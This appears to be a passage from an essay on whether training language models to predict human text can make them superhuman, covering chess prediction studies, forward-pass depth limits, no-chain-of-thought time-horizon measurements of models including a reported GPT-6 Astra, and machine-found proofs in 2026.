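In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks called Maia on games from the chess website Lichess, each on players at one skill level. The Maia networks predicted around half of the moves that people made, more than Stockfish or Leela, two engines that can beat any human. Each network was best at predicting players near the level it had trained on. So predicting people's moves better didn't require playing better than they do.

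Such a model can be made to play better, though. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves in games between players rated no higher than 1000, roughly beginner level. When the network always chose the move it gave the highest probability, it played at a level of about 1500. This works like a majority vote. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move any one of them would make.

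The improvement disappeared when the network instead chose moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, because it then made mistakes about as often as the players had. Even with the original method, a network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because their mistakes were less varied. Whether or not the networks surpassed the players they learned from, they played far worse than a good human player. In these experiments, a predictor did better than any single person it learned from, but it did so by combining what those people already knew.

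### How the number of layers limits a forward pass

Broad knowledge and the ability to weigh many clues at once can help a model predict scientific results and chess moves. Other tasks require a long sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before, and a forward pass can perform only a strictly limited number of these steps.

In an ordinary language model, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the current token and at earlier ones. If the network has 100 layers, a chain of dependent steps leading to its prediction can pass through at most 100 of them, whether the preceding text is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. Extra text only lets the network do more computation in parallel.

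A model can get past this limit by writing out its own steps, but not when it is predicting someone else's text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, based on work at Google DeepMind, describes how to measure the limit as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could read, such as a written token.

Predicting some text takes more sequential steps than a network can do. Suppose a web page gives a 600-digit number N that is the product of two secret primes. It then gives the result of starting with 2 and repeating one step ten million times: square the number, divide by N and keep the remainder. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. But each squaring needs the result of the last, and nobody knows a shortcut that doesn't involve factoring N. Cryptographers rely on this to make puzzles that take a fixed time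 to solve, however many computers you have. A network with a few hundred layers can't do ten million steps in sequence, however wide it is, so it would lose about 1,400 nats on the answer.

Most text that takes hours to write shows many of the author's intermediate steps. But authors leave out most of their failed attempts, so the model may have to predict the result of a search that the text doesn't show.

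A network can learn to do part of such a search in one pass. In their dialogue, dxu and habryka discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose network learned to predict the moves that a long search would choose. The network alone must therefore do something like looking ahead, but its predictions stop improving at some point, and adding a real search makes the program stronger. dxu and habryka also point out that a human brain can do only a limited amount in half a second, so people's ability to reason for hours must come from returning repeatedly to their earlier thoughts.

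If a step in the brain takes roughly a hundredth of a second, Yudkowsky's figure of 200 serial steps corresponds to about two seconds of thought, while an hour of thought contains about 360,000 steps. A model that does an hour's work in one pass must replace nearly all of those steps with parallel computation or stored knowledge.

### How much human work fits into one pass

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested how well models solve maths problems when they must answer immediately, without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long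 a typical entrant in a school maths competition would need, not measurements.

He also found that some models did better when filler, such as counting, came between the problem and the answer. Filler gives the network more room for parallel work without lengthening the longest chain of sequential steps. A commenter suggested that the filler might instead help just by making the prompt look more like one where a correct answer is expected, and proposed telling the model that the filler was a distraction to see whether the benefit disappeared.

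Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended the measurements to other subjects. The time horizon without written reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. Some of the paper's questions test factual recall, so its time horizons don't measure only reasoning.

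Then, in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than the trend predicted. The forecast from data up to April 2026 was that models might pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for maths alone.

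Rohan Subramani suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, and made up new questions to find out. Each one requires several facts in a row. In one, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made it longer by describing Belgrade indirectly:

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
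|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital on the Danube before the sea | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra and Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, both had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning. Subramani concluded that Astra can manage four or five steps of this kind and Sol two or three. The questions were new, so Astra can't have memorised the answers and must have combined facts inside the network.

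But people can do this too. Subramani thinks anyone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes even the questions Astra often misses. Astra never solved a puzzle that required working out a simple code from one example. Other models fail at even easier tasks. Another commenter reported that GPT-5.5 can't reliably replace every multiple of 7 with a word when counting down from 100 without written reasoning.

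A model can do maths in one pass that would take a person half an hour, yet fail a two-minute quiz, because a network that stores a fact in its early layers can't retrieve it after a later layer has computed which fact is needed. Subramani thinks Astra does better because it is a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it answers. This gives it more than one chance to look up a fact, and the state carries much more information than a written token would. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats the details of Astra's design as rumour. If Subramani is right, the depth limit remains, but developers can raise it without adding parameters.

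These results bear on Yudkowsky's example of the rap battle. A model with a time horizon of 30 minutes can sometimes produce in one pass an answer that took its author 30 minutes. That is superhuman if both must answer immediately, but not if the author may take the 30 minutes, because the author also solved the problem. Astra's results show what a network can do in one pass, but not that predicting text would have taught it to do this, because Astra has had extensive training beyond prediction.

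### Copying human steps or doing something else

In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. The loss doesn't show which. He proposed testing this by having the model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then having it predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same story and seeing what conclusion that person reaches.

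If the predicted reasoning gives better forecasts, the model gets a significant part of its ability from copying steps that people use. Those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons whether a model or a person uses them. If the direct forecast is better, the model has learned things that don't appear in the reasoning people write down. Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways. Models have learned a lot about how news stories turn out that nobody could put into words, but he thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work. He wrote that a predictor would have practically no use for the copied steps only in the limit.

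In this test, predicting a person's reasoning gives the model many more forward passes than forecasting directly, so it might do better even if the reasoning steps were useless. An experimenter could check this by replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length. A good prediction of a person should also include that person's mistakes, so the quality of the forecast depends on whom the model is asked to predict. Even if the direct forecasts did better, they would also have to beat those of good human forecasters with the same information to show superhuman ability.

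The closest experiment is by Wen and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 in two ways to pick the better of two AI research ideas. The version trained to answer immediately was right on 77 percent of all 1,585 test pairs, while the version trained to write out its reasoning first was right on only 48 percent.

Direct prediction scored clearly higher, but the gap may partly reflect how the test was set up. The second version learned from reasoning written by GPT-4.1 itself, which was hardly better than chance at the task, so the examples may have been poor. GPT-4.1 also wasn't asked to predict how a human expert would think. The scoring may also have favoured immediate answers. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Written reasoning can easily differ each time, which makes inconsistent answers more likely.

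BrainBench gives some indirect evidence. If models judged abstracts by copying the way experts think, the same items should be difficult for both. Item difficulty correlated at only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between models. The true correlation with experts is probably higher, because each item had only about five human judgements, which makes the measure of expert difficulty very noisy. Even so, the models seem to rely on something other than the experts' reasoning.

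Most of the progress in software and maths came from letting models write out their steps, which suggests that it didn't depend on models internally computing things their authors could not. But developers rewarded those models for reaching correct answers, so the steps may no longer be copies of anything a person would write. Settling Christiano's question would require running his test on a base model, using events from after its training data ended.

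### The proofs of 2026

In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two results that OpenAI's systems proved. One is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI released that proof with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The other result, L = BPL, means that randomness adds no power to a computer with very little memory.

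Nobody had proved either statement before, so these systems did something that the authors of their training text could not, and they can't have copied the proofs from that text. But developers also train such systems with rewards, not only on prediction, and let them write out very long chains of reasoning. The proofs therefore don't show that reaching a low loss on human text forced the ability to develop, or that any network could have found the proofs in a single forward pass.
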